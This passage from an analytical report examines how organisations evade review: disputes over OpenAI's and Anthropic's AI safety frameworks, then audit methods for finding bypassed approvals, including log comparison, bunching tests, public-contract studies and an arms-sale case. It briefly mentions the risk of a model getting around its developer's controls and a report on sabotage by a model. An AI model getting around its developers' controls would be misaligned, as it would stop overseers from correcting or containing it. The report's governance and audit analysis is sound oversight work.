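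The second dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required, which would also have breached a California law. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Its experts, including the SAG, had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

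OpenAI and The Midas Project can both cite the same row of the framework's main table. The column describing the risk mentions a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to this requirement, while The Midas Project takes the requirement as written.

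OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a safeguard against a risk may be pointless if the risk can't arise. Elsewhere in the framework, "lack of autonomous capability" is one of the arguments that can show a model is safe enough. But this also supports the Midas Project's position, because an argument for a model's safety belongs in the Safeguards Report, where the SAG must assess the evidence for it. On OpenAI's reading, a judgement that the model lacks autonomy removes the requirement before anyone has to write the report.

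The exemption is also weak because the framework classes long-range autonomy as a "Research Category", a group for abilities that OpenAI either can't yet measure rigorously or doesn't consider a direct danger on their own. A company should be reluctant to waive a requirement based on a measurement it considers immature.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though the wording is unclear enough for an honest disagreement. The requirement applies to large-scale internal use, so a reviewer would also need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. If the SAG considered the question, as OpenAI says, the release did not bypass the SAG, and any failure was a breach of the framework's requirements after a review. The SAG can settle ambiguities only about whether the framework covers a model, so its power doesn't clearly include disputes about which safeguards a covered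 model needs.

### Changing the rule before it applies

A company can also avoid a requirement by changing it. This is lawful if the right people approve the change, and policies in a fast-moving field need frequent correction. A change made shortly before the rule would have restricted a particular decision deserves more scrutiny, because the company already knows how the old rule would affect that decision.

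On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection it required against theft of its more dangerous models. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to withstand. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

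Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because it was unclear how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders.

Stopping an employee who needs access to a model for her job is much harder than stopping an outsider, so there was a case for leaving insiders out of the standard, though it would have been more convincing six months earlier. The timing suggests the coming release prompted the revision, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. If the board approved the change, it was a lawful rule change, not a bypass. Outsiders had only eight days to object, and the current policy lets Anthropic publish a revision on the day it takes effect, which gives them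 even less time.

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. For models that could greatly speed up research, protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access is now one of those recommendations.

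Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still requires delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information about competitors needed to tell whether either situation applies, so the requirement will rarely oblige it to act. Anthropic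 clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but a reviewer cannot enforce an optional pause.

Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee may have joined the company, or a campaigner may have defended it, because of the earlier pledge. This objection holds even if the new policy is wiser. The company could answer that it had always described the policy as a living document, but most readers would expect such a document to gain better tests and clearer thresholds, not to lose its central commitment.

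On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The new policy sets a higher threshold for automated research, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

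But Anthropic still wrote about those risks. It published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement, and the new policy requires regular Risk Reports. The policy also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The rewrite therefore strengthened some of the oversight but removed most of the obligation to stop. The change was lawful, assuming the board approved it, and no public evidence links it to a particular model that the company wanted to exempt.

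OpenAI's framework had contained a narrower escape clause since April 2025. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the reduction. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. A reviewer can check whether OpenAI made the announcement much more easily than how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

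OpenAI had a different problem with a late rule in August 2026. Its framework said the company expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. If a model did reach that level, the company was to halt its further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. As of 18 August, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

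OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold, and left many of Astra's workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements. Other training and evaluation of Astra continued under those requirements. The company may have regarded them as the missing Critical standard, though it did not say so in its announcement. In that case, it kept to its framework. If they were only a temporary measure, the framework required a complete halt. The SAG, which reviews changes to the framework, should have a record of whether the requirements were the Critical standard or a temporary measure.

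## Detecting decisions that avoided review

A committee's log lists only the matters that reached it, so a search for missed decisions has to start with other records. A board secretary could compare these records with the log every quarter. Closer checks on documents, questions from staff and a statistical test for contracts kept just below the review threshold can reveal decisions that this comparison misses. Much of the evidence for these additional methods comes from audits of American city contracts, because the rule is simple (the city council must approve contracts above a set value) and many of the records are public.

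### Compare the log with records the committee doesn't control

In Washington, D.C., the Council must approve most contracts worth more than $1 million in a 12-month period before the city awards them. DCist reported that the public school system asked for approval of two food-service contracts, worth about $40 million, months after awarding them. When the Council asked about other contracts, the school system admitted that it had not properly submitted 42. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General then ran its own tests and found 16 more (*District Compliance with the Home Rule Act, PPRA, and District Code Evaluation*, 2025). Altogether, 58 of the 70 school contracts above the limit had missed the Council's approval or, for pandemic emergencies, the notice legally required instead. They were worth nearly $400 million.

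If the Council had relied on the school system's list, it would have missed more than a quarter of the cases. The omissions may have been innocent, since nine of the 16 dated from the 2020 financial year and the school system may have been answering about a shorter period. But a committee needs a second source to tell whether a list is complete.

A safety committee at an AI developer could ask the legal department for signed contracts, the finance department for payment records, the engineers for model access logs, and the product managers for launch dates. A reviewer should then check each entry in these records against the committee's log. Starting from the log would find only the matters the committee already knew about. Access logs are especially useful because they cover free trials, which involve no payment, and internal use, which involves no contract.

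Using several records helps because any one of them may have gaps. For the next report in the series, also titled *District Compliance with the Home Rule Act, PPRA, and District Code Evaluation* (2026), the inspector general's staff examined 486 contracts at two other city agencies, using the agencies' own information, public contract databases and the Council's legislative records. The agencies had generally obtained approval, but the chief financial officer's office had paid the investment adviser Aon more than $1 million a year without it. These payments did not appear in the city's system for tracking spending because Aon had sent its invoices directly to the office's staff.

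### Compare the dates

A decision can appear in the log and still have bypassed the committee if it took effect before it was approved. According to Axios' *Audit reveals San Diego spent millions on contracts without required approval* (2024), the city auditor found that 42% of contract changes, worth $155 million, had reached the city council late. A late request pressures councillors to approve it, because a refusal could interrupt city services. In D.C., the school system submitted 22 contracts, worth $132 million, for approval after the fact, and the Council approved them all. The contracts may all have been sound, but the school system had also warned that stopping payment could harm students and teachers.

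Reviewers can detect decisions that avoided review by checking whether the work or access began before approval. The Washington Times (2020) described how the D.C. mayor's office renewed contracts for part of a year, for under $1 million, and sought approval for the full year's cost only when the partial period ended. A city procurement official replied that the process was working as intended. The Washington Informer reported that the Council considered nearly two dozen such contracts in one day. Each part-year contract complies with the limit on its own, but the service's start date shows that the yearlong arrangement began before the Council saw it.

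Managers may also rush decisions through before a rule takes effect. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which a public body chooses a supplier without competition, for the four months before a presidential election. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) found that direct contracting rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban and fell by 95% during it. Signing early was lawful and may often have been good planning. Still, a committee that has announced a stricter rule should expect a similar rush and read what managers sign in the two weeks before the rule takes effect.

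### Ask for the approval document

Helen Toner reportedly asked for the papers on three GPT-4 features and learned that the DSB had approved only one. A reviewer should also ask for the approval document and check that it covers the decision that took effect, because approval for a trial with 50 users doesn't cover a launch to 5,000. The document should match the decision on the model version, customers, value and any conditions.

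A missing document is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the approval is missing too. *Short Take*, a note from the law firm Jackson Kelly, describes an audit of staff payment cards at the General Services Administration, a US federal agency. In a random sample of 35 purchases, 23 lacked the necessary documents. The auditors asked whether staff had the documents but hadn't uploaded them. This resolved six cases and left 17, nearly half the sample.

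It seems fair to give people a week or two to find the written approval and, if they can't, to record the decision as unapproved, even if someone remembers approving it. A longer search may not help. The D.C. school system could not find 12 of its 70 written contracts in its databases, paper files or thumb drives.

### Sample the matters judged out of scope

The chief financial officer's office managed a fund that pays for retired city employees' health and life insurance. It awarded Aon a $950,000 contract for the fund in January 2021 and raised it to $1.45 million in May. The contract did not go to the Council because an earlier internal order allowed the office's head of procurement to approve contracts for this fund, and for five others, without the Council.

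The legal rationale for the order was that the Council's approval applied only to money from the city budget. But in 2018 the Council had made the fund's expenses subject to its budget process. The office's own lawyers concluded in May 2022 that contracts for the fund needed approval, and the office removed the fund from the order the following month. The office still disputes the inspector general's finding, arguing that it holds the money in trust for the beneficiaries and that the Aon payments did not come from the city budget.

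A reviewer therefore needs a list of every matter that someone judged to be out of scope, including standing exemptions like this order. If the list is long, the committee should choose a random sample itself, because managers would be tempted to offer their best cases. If a share *p* of the judgements are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of cases are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Finding no errors in 59 cases would suggest that the error rate is below 5%, though the committee could still have missed one very important case.

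It therefore makes sense to search for suspicious cases as well. In a 2008 review of US government payment cards, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used random samples to test whether controls worked and data mining to find examples of fraud and abuse. Reviewers should keep the two sets of results separate, because if eight of ten hand-picked cases turn out to be bypasses, that doesn't mean 80% of all cases are.

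### Give staff a direct line to the committee

Tasha McCauley learned of Microsoft's test in India because an employee happened to catch her after a meeting. A committee can rely less on chance to learn of such decisions by giving staff a way to reach its chair or secretary without going through management.

The line should take questions as well as complaints. Between 2020 and 2023 the D.C. school system had no written purchasing procedures of its own, and the inspector general blamed its failures on poor guidance, training and supervision. Some of its staff may not have known that a contract needed the Council's approval. Such an employee would see no wrongdoing to report, but might well ask, "Does this need to go to the committee?"

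Other people may stay quiet because they fear punishment. D.C. law allows the suspension or dismissal of employees who knowingly circumvent the Council's approval. This penalty is reasonable, but it could discourage someone who realises in June that her own team skipped a review in March from reporting it. The committee could promise to count prompt self-reporting strongly in her favour. It should also check each tip against documents before acting on it, since the sender may have misunderstood the remit or dislike a colleague.

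### Test for contracts just below the threshold

Splitting a contract or understating its value can escape all of the comparisons above, because each contract's recorded value is below the threshold. A reviewer who looks at many contracts together may still find *bunching*, which means that more contracts fall just below a threshold than the number at nearby values would suggest.

Suppose contracts above €1 million need a committee's review. Based on the neighbouring value bands, a reviewer expects 40 contracts between €950,000 and €1 million but finds 70. If contracts arise independently, the count should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. Here that is √40, or about 6.3, so the excess of 30 contracts is about 4.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 70 or more contracts about once in 90,000 tries.

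The evidence is weaker than this because the prediction of 40 is an estimate. If the reviewer averaged four neighbouring bands to get it, the combined standard deviation is √(40 + 10), or about 7.1, and the excess falls to 4.2 standard deviations. Contracts also come in clusters, for example when one building project needs six similar contracts in a month. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño allowed for influences that affect many similar public bodies in the same year, their margin of error grew about fivefold, but the excess they had found remained clear.

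Among the neighbouring bands, the one just above €1 million is a poor basis for the prediction. Managers may have moved contracts out of it, which would make the prediction too low and the estimated excess too large.

Even a very clear excess doesn't show which contracts avoided review. The reviewer expected 40 of the 70 contracts in this band even without evasion, so only 30 of them (43%) are excess. Accusing the manager of a randomly chosen contract in the band of evasion would probably be wrong.

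The test also needs many contracts. If a committee expects two in the band and finds five, chance alone would produce five or more about 5% of the time. The committee would do better to read all five. A safety committee at an AI developer will often be in this position, since it may see only a few large partnerships each year.

### Decide which contracts to investigate

To find which of the 70 contracts deserve attention, the reviewer can look for groups that share a supplier and a purpose, have close dates and together exceed the threshold. These examples are invented to show how the signs can be used together.

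| Contracts | Supplier and purpose | Signed | Combined value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €980,000 and €965,000 | Same supplier, data labelling for one model | 3 and 11 March | €1.945 million | Ask for the original budget request; this was probably one purchase |
| €970,000 and €985,000 | Two suppliers, storage for one project | 6 and 7 May | €1.955 million | Ask why the project needed two contracts |
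| €990,000 and €960,000 | Same supplier, office repairs in two cities | February and October | €1.95 million | Check when the second repair became necessary; these were probably separate |
| €975,000 | One supplier, one software licence | June | None | Check for later increases |

Combined value is of little help here because any two contracts in the band, each worth at least €950,000, add up to more than €1 million. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño set aside the same measure in their data for this reason. The measure is more informative for smaller contracts, such as three of €400,000 for the same job.

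Checking what the buyer knew at the start is a better way to detect split purchases than searching only for repeated suppliers. US government guidance on payment cards, *14-5. Split Purchases*, treats several purchases as a split if the buyer knew the total requirement at the time of the first one and that total exceeded the limit. This includes purchases from several suppliers, which a search for repeated suppliers could miss, and purchases by several employees under the same supervisor. It also includes monthly bills that stay under the limit when the known yearly total does not.

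IACRC, an anti-corruption resource centre, regards several awards to one company just below a limit as a strong indicator of possible corruption. It also advises investigators to watch for a small firm that wins such contracts for many unrelated goods or services, since it may be a shell company. But a company might win repeated contracts because it does good work, so a reviewer should look for other signs before drawing a conclusion.

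Aon's $950,000 contract would have looked suspicious in a test like this, although the office had little reason to keep it below $1 million because it believed the contract was exempt at any price. The later increase to $1.45 million was the useful clue. A reviewer can find such increases by comparing each contract's value at signing with its current value.

### Studies of public contracts

Czech public contracts offer a good test because the thresholds were new. A reform in July 2006 allowed public bodies to invite at least five bidders of their choice for contracts below certain values. Above those values, any company could still bid. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contract values bunched just below the new thresholds for construction and services, and less so for goods.

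The details here come from an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015). Palguta and Pertold used records of more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010. They grouped the contracts into narrow value bands, fitted a smooth curve to the counts in bands away from the threshold, and measured how far the counts just below the threshold exceeded the curve. The excess was 581 contracts for construction, 282 for goods and 501 for services, together equal to 11% of the contracts that public bodies awarded under the new procedure.

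Palguta and Pertold then compared the same value bands before and after the reform. In the last band below the threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. This comparison is more convincing than the smooth curve, because any habit of choosing round numbers should also have existed before 2006.

They also found that the chance of a company with anonymous owners winning a contract roughly tripled just below the threshold. This is consistent with officials favouring firms in which they had a hidden interest, though it doesn't prove that they did so in any particular case. Anonymous companies won only 2.6% of all the contracts in the data, so even with a tripled chance they probably won a minority of the bunched contracts. Officials may also have kept contracts below the threshold to save their organisation time or to save themselves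 work.

The much larger Colombian study by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, a preprint from October 2026, covers about 512,000 competitive purchases between 2015 and 2026. Colombian law sets two purchase thresholds for each public body, based on its budget. The body can use a quick procedure for purchases below the lower threshold and must normally hold an open tender for those above the higher one. Both thresholds rise every January with the minimum wage.

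There were 49,631 excess purchases below the small-purchase threshold and 3,157 below the tender threshold. They made up 86% and 63% of all purchases within 5% below each threshold, so most purchases in the band were excess, unlike in the invented case. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching where each threshold had been a year earlier.

Purchases bunched below the tender threshold attracted an estimated 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for those just above it. Their discounts were also smaller, at 4.6% instead of 8.7%. But officials chose which purchases to keep below the threshold, so those purchases may have been different to begin with. About 46% of the contracts later grew past the threshold, which Colombian law often permits.

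Most of the excess apparently did not come from splitting. For each small purchase, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for others that the same body made within 45 days for the same kind of product. Bunched purchases were no more likely than others to have a match, but they were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2%. This measure would miss splits that took longer than 45 days or used different product labels.

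*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) also studied Colombia, and distinguished between contracts whose value officials had lowered and contracts they had split. If officials only lower values, the number of contracts missing just above a threshold should match the excess below it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño report that the study found such a match for small purchases by national bodies, but in their own figures the missing contracts account for less than half of the excess there. Nobody has yet explained the difference.

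Bunching doesn't always mean the public got a worse deal. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found substantial bunching in US federal contracts, but also that the contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse after the award. If that is true of an organisation's own contracts, its threshold may be too low. This would be a good reason to raise the threshold openly, but it would not give managers the right to bypass it on their own.

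### Other causes of bunching

Round numbers are the most common innocent explanation for requests just below a review threshold. A manager with a budget of "just under a million" may ask for €990,000 without knowing that any committee exists. In the Colombian sample, 28% of purchases were for exact multiples of one million pesos. Removing them changed the result little, which suggests that rounding was not the main cause there.

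People may also choose the threshold amount because it is a convenient figure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found small spikes at the thresholds even among purchases the thresholds did not apply to. They estimated that this habit could explain roughly a tenth of the bunching. About 12,600 purchases were for exactly the small-purchase limit, which the law allows.

Other rules may have the same threshold. If a department head can sign contracts of up to €1 million without the finance director, the bunching may have nothing to do with the safety committee. A manager might also have negotiated a €1.05 million price down to €990,000, or dropped part of the project that nobody needed. Either would add to the excess while saving money.

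A committee can test some of these explanations by changing the threshold. If the threshold drops from €1 million to €800,000 and the spike moves with it, round numbers are probably not the cause. If the spike stays at €1 million, the committee should look for another rule or habit. It could also check contracts that never need its review, which should show a similar spike if the cause is ordinary budgeting.

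### How the bypasses came to light

The table lists the main proven, probable and attempted bypasses described so far, and how someone discovered them.

| Case | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 features that the DSB had not approved | A director reportedly asked for the papers |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | An employee told a director |
| The claim that a GPT-4 model needed no DSB review | Mira Murati checked it with the general counsel |
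| The Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine negotiations | Auditors compared them with the procedure for other contracts |
| Boeing's description of MCAS | Congressional investigators obtained records after two crashes |
| US meat and poultry labels | A newspaper reported the new requirements |
| Kostal's pay offers | The company sent them to the workers, who brought a legal claim |
| D.C. school contracts | The school system sought late approval, the Council asked about others, and the inspector general found more |
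| Aon's contract in D.C. | The inspector general examined 486 contracts |
| Late contract changes in San Diego | The city auditor examined them |

In the three OpenAI cases, discovery depended on one person asking a question or speaking up. The labels and the pay offers were impossible to hide because they had to reach the people they affected. Boeing's records came out only after 346 people had died. Auditors were able to make several of the other discoveries only because somebody had kept enough records to compare.

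Cases that nobody has found are probably more likely than known ones to involve a few people who trust one another, a decision that nobody wrote down, and an outcome that harmed no one or harmed people who never learned the cause. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to which routes people use most often. If a committee has found no bypasses, management may be honest, or the committee may not have looked in the right records.

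Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many decisions that avoided review are still undiscovered. Suppose Ana searches payment records and finds 20 such decisions. Ben separately searches access logs and finds 15, of which 10 are also on Ana's list. Ben found half of Ana's cases, so his 15 may be about half of all cases, which would put the total at around 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a decision that leaves no payment record may well leave no access record either.

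## Judging whether a missed review was evasion

When a search finds a decision that missed review, the committee has to decide whether it was evasion. The judgment matters because a manager who evaded review may lose her job, whereas the main remedy for misreading an unclear charter is to clarify it. People rarely confess, so the committee has to infer the motive from what they knew and did at the time.

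### What to ask

| Question | Useful evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the text cover the matter? | The remit as it stood that day; earlier rulings; legal advice dated before the decision | Advice that someone obtained afterwards |
| Who knew? | Emails, drafts, meeting invitations, training records | One person knew about the decision and another knew the rule |
| Was another route normal for such cases? | What happened to the last ten or twenty similar matters | A habit that began as a way round review |
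| Was there time to ask? | When the need arose, when the decision took effect, how fast the committee usually answers | A deadline the decision-maker set |
| Did anyone tell the committee promptly? | The date of the first message, and whether it came before discovery | Silence from someone who didn't know the rule |
| Did the decision-maker gain from the route? | Earlier objections by the committee; a launch date or bonus that a review would have put at risk | A gain that any route would have brought |

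If the remit clearly covered the matter, a gap in its wording can't explain the missed review. If it didn't, the reviewer should find out what people believed at the time. The D.C. finance office, for example, probably believed the standing order that exempted Aon's contract, even if the order was wrong.

Evasion requires someone who knew about the decision and also knew that it needed review. In a large company, a sales manager may sign a contract without knowing that it needs review, while a lawyer who has read the committee's charter doesn't know about the contract. The company should have connected them, but neither has evaded review. The reviewer should therefore find out whether and when someone told the manager about the rule. If she learned of it and signed the next day without contacting the committee, that suggests evasion.

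An unusual route also needs an explanation. The EU's joint negotiation team was absent only from Ursula von der Leyen's vaccine talks, so habit can't explain its absence. Urgency is a weak explanation if a team spent six weeks planning a trial and the committee normally answers in three days.

A manager who reports her own missed review within a day or two probably wasn't trying to hide it, although some people wait until a decision is irreversible and then report it openly. Silence is harder to interpret, because someone who didn't know about the rule would also say nothing.

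Personal gain is the weakest evidence of the six, because almost everyone saves time by skipping a review. Suppose that 10 of every 100 missed reviews are evasion, and that the manager saved time in nine of those ten but also in 63 of the 90 innocent cases. Knowing that she saved time raises the probability of evasion only from 10% to 9 in 72, or 12.5%. Now suppose that in six of the ten evasions and three of the innocent cases, somebody renamed the project just after learning that it needed review. Knowing about the renaming raises the probability to 6 in 9, or 67%. If only one missed review in 100 were evasion, and the rates of renaming within each group stayed the same, the probability would rise to just 15%, so a committee's judgement depends partly on how common it thinks evasion is.

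Sometimes the evidence doesn't show what people intended. The important conversation may not have been recorded, or five people may have agreed to a decision for five different reasons. A manager may have wanted both to meet a deadline and to avoid an awkward meeting, and may not know which mattered more. In such cases, the committee should record a bypass with the motive not established, and shouldn't punish anyone for evasion.

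### How common evasion is

Several researchers think fears of evasion are exaggerated. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, asked whether US agencies issue guidance to avoid the public notice and comment that a binding rule requires. Notice and comment is a different procedure from OIRA review, but agencies may be similarly tempted to avoid it. President George W. Bush's 2007 order on guidance made most agencies list their significant guidance documents, defined almost the same way as significant rules. Raso counted 723 such documents in effect in August 2008. The same agencies had issued 9,338 significant rules since 1993, about 13 times as many.

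Raso also found little sign that agencies used guidance strategically. If they did, agency heads who were running out of time would prefer guidance because it is quicker to issue than rules. In five agencies between 1996 and 2006, the ratio of guidance documents to rules peaked at 11.4 in a president's third year and was only 2.3 in the eighth. A new administration would also rewrite its predecessor's guidance if it contained contentious policy, since guidance is easy to change. Raso's counts for each agency show that Bush's appointees modified 103 of the 723 documents, or 14%, though he gives the figure as 11.8%. The transportation department accounted for 69 of the 103, and many of its changes were technical. In the other agencies, the share was under 6%.

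These results are reassuring but incomplete. The ratios for the seventh and eighth years come from a single president, Bill Clinton. The count of 723 leaves out the independent agencies and the Food and Drug Administration, which Raso describes as a heavy user of guidance. More seriously, the agencies decided which of their own documents were significant, so an official who wanted to avoid attention could have kept her documents off the list. Raso answers that the White House budget office could correct the labels, and that interest groups had good reason to report false ones. This is convincing for guidance that affects a whole industry, but less so for an obscure document.

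In *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect*, Acs and Cameron used data from 1995 to 2010 to test whether close review by OIRA leads agencies to split large rules. If it does, the agencies OIRA audits most heavily should issue fewer rules above the $100 million threshold and more below it. Presidents also influence agencies through appointments, which could distort the result, so Acs and Cameron compared 18 agencies under OIRA review with seven independent commissions, whose members the president appoints but whose rules OIRA did not then review.

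The heavily audited agencies issued more of the smaller rules. The estimated effect on large rules was negative, as we would expect if agencies were splitting them, but its standard error was bigger than the estimate itself, so the data fit a considerable fall in large rules about as well as no fall at all. The study's finding of no "clear-cut evidence" of avoidance therefore doesn't show that agencies don't split rules.

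Officials may also bypass a review to save time. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty but not for an executive agreement. Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake argued in 2009 that presidents use executive agreements mainly for efficiency rather than to avoid senators, because the treaty procedure is too slow for the number of agreements a modern government makes.

However, Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith found in 2020 that the executive branch had failed to report many executive agreements to Congress properly. The efficiency that may justify choosing an agreement over a treaty is a poor reason not to send Congress a copy. Congress tightened the reporting law in 2022.

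Raso later studied two statutes that require agencies to analyse certain effects of their rules, such as the effects on small businesses. According to Mendelson and Wiener, who describe his unpublished 2013 manuscript, he found that some agencies avoided these requirements and inferred that they were more likely to do so when the risk of losing in court was low.

The number of documents that bypass a procedure is poor evidence for or against evasion. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* reports that federal guidance grew by 46% between autumn 2020 and summer 2022, to almost 110,000 items. But a leaflet explaining a tax form counts as much toward that total as a policy that should have been a rule.

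On this evidence, a committee should start by assuming that a missed review has an innocent cause, but hold that assumption less firmly if nobody would have punished the bypass. Courts usually don't enforce the rules of a company's internal safety committee, so evasion may be more common there than in the agencies Raso first studied.

### A hard case: arms for Saudi Arabia and the UAE

In May 2019 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that an emergency existed, which allowed arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan to skip the usual review by Congress. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020), the certification covered 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of them, in six cases for more than a year. Their main concern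 was the number of civilians that Saudi-led air strikes were killing in Yemen.

A hold is a custom with no legal force. The State Department informally tells the relevant committees about a large transfer and generally waits if a member raises serious concerns. The Arms Export Control Act requires only a later, formal notice, which for these countries must come 30 days in advance. Congress can use that time to pass a resolution blocking the transfer. The Secretary can waive the 30 days in an emergency, which the Act doesn't define.

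The inspector general's office concluded that Pompeo had carried out the certification in accordance with the Act, but it did not judge whether there was an emergency. CNN (2020), which saw an unredacted copy of the report, reported that the department had ordered the removal of references to how much of the arms had been transferred. Engel (2020), the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent the committee's members the full text, which contains enough detail to try out the six questions.

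The Act plainly covered the 22 transfers, and Pompeo knew about the holds. He had asked his staff for ways to proceed, and on 3 April they proposed the emergency power. Presidents had used this power only three times before, in 1979, 1984 and 1990, each time citing a particular war or invasion. Pompeo gained from using the emergency power because it released arms that members of Congress had been holding up. But he notified Congress and announced the decision the day after he made it, so he did not conceal it.

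The department also had time for the ordinary procedure. It could have given formal notice on 3 April despite the holds, and the 30 days would have ended on 3 May, almost three weeks before Pompeo certified the emergency on 23 May.

Pompeo justified his decision by citing repeated attacks on Saudi Arabia and the UAE by Houthi forces in Yemen, who used drones and missiles of Iranian design. Officials told the inspector general's office that the decision coincided with increased threats from Iran. If the danger grew sharply in May, the department could not have known in April how little time it would have. But staff were already citing Iranian threats as the basis for an emergency in April, and on 4 May Pompeo asked them to finish the certification by 24 May, a 20-day deadline that suggests planning more than alarm.

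By the office's review in late 2019, the buyers had received only four of the 22 transfers in full, and the department expected deliveries for five others to begin in 2020 or later. JURIST's *US State Department did not evaluate civilian risk* (2020) reported that the timeline and the small number of deliveries raised doubts about the emergency. Germanos, in *'Emergency Was A Sham'*, quoted Engel's harsher verdict that the emergency was a sham. Slow delivery is weaker evidence of a false emergency than it seems, because a signed deal may reassure an ally or deter an enemy before any weapons arrive. Guided bombs and missiles were also among the first items delivered.

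The request for ways to proceed with the transfers is the best evidence of motive, because it came before the proposal to declare an emergency. It suggests that Pompeo chose the emergency power at least partly to get past Congress, even if he also believed the threat was serious. This was probably evasion. The inspector general's office found no breach of the Act, but a lawful route can still prevent the review that the law was meant to provide.

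Congress might have failed to stop the sales even with a normal review. It passed three bills to block the transfers, but President Trump vetoed them in July and the Senate failed to override him. By June, however, the department had already issued all 13 export licences in the package, so Congress lost its chance to debate those sales before they could go ahead. The inspector general's office also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the guided munitions or taken full measures to reduce it, though the department disagreed that it had to. Concern about those casualties was the main reason for the holds, so the emergency route removed outside scrutiny of a risk that the inspector general's office found the department had not adequately addressed itself.

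The office also found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE that were too small to require notifying Congress. For countries such as Saudi Arabia, the department must notify Congress of a transfer only if it is worth more than $14 million for major defence equipment, or $50 million for other equipment. The 4,221 transfers were worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, more than the whole emergency package, although the average was only about $2.7 million. Al-Monitor (2020) said the department had found at least two legal ways round the freeze.

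Most of these 4,221 approvals were probably not bypasses, because Congress chose not to see small transfers when it set the thresholds. The exceptions are components of precision-guided munitions, since Congress was holding larger transfers of similar items. In 2018 and 2019 a senior official told the Secretary that the department intended to keep approving such components despite the holds, so the department used the gap knowingly. But it had approved such components as early as January 2017, and the office did not report that anyone had split a larger sale. An auditor would need the value and date of each approval to check for splitting.

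### Deciding whether a response is worth its cost

Mendelson and Wiener argue that before a committee closes off a bypass, it should assess its response in the way OIRA assesses a regulation. It should estimate how much harm the avoidance does, list the possible responses, including doing nothing, and compare their costs and benefits. The costs include any new ways around review that people will find. Some avoidance may be worth tolerating if the costs of stopping it would exceed the benefits.

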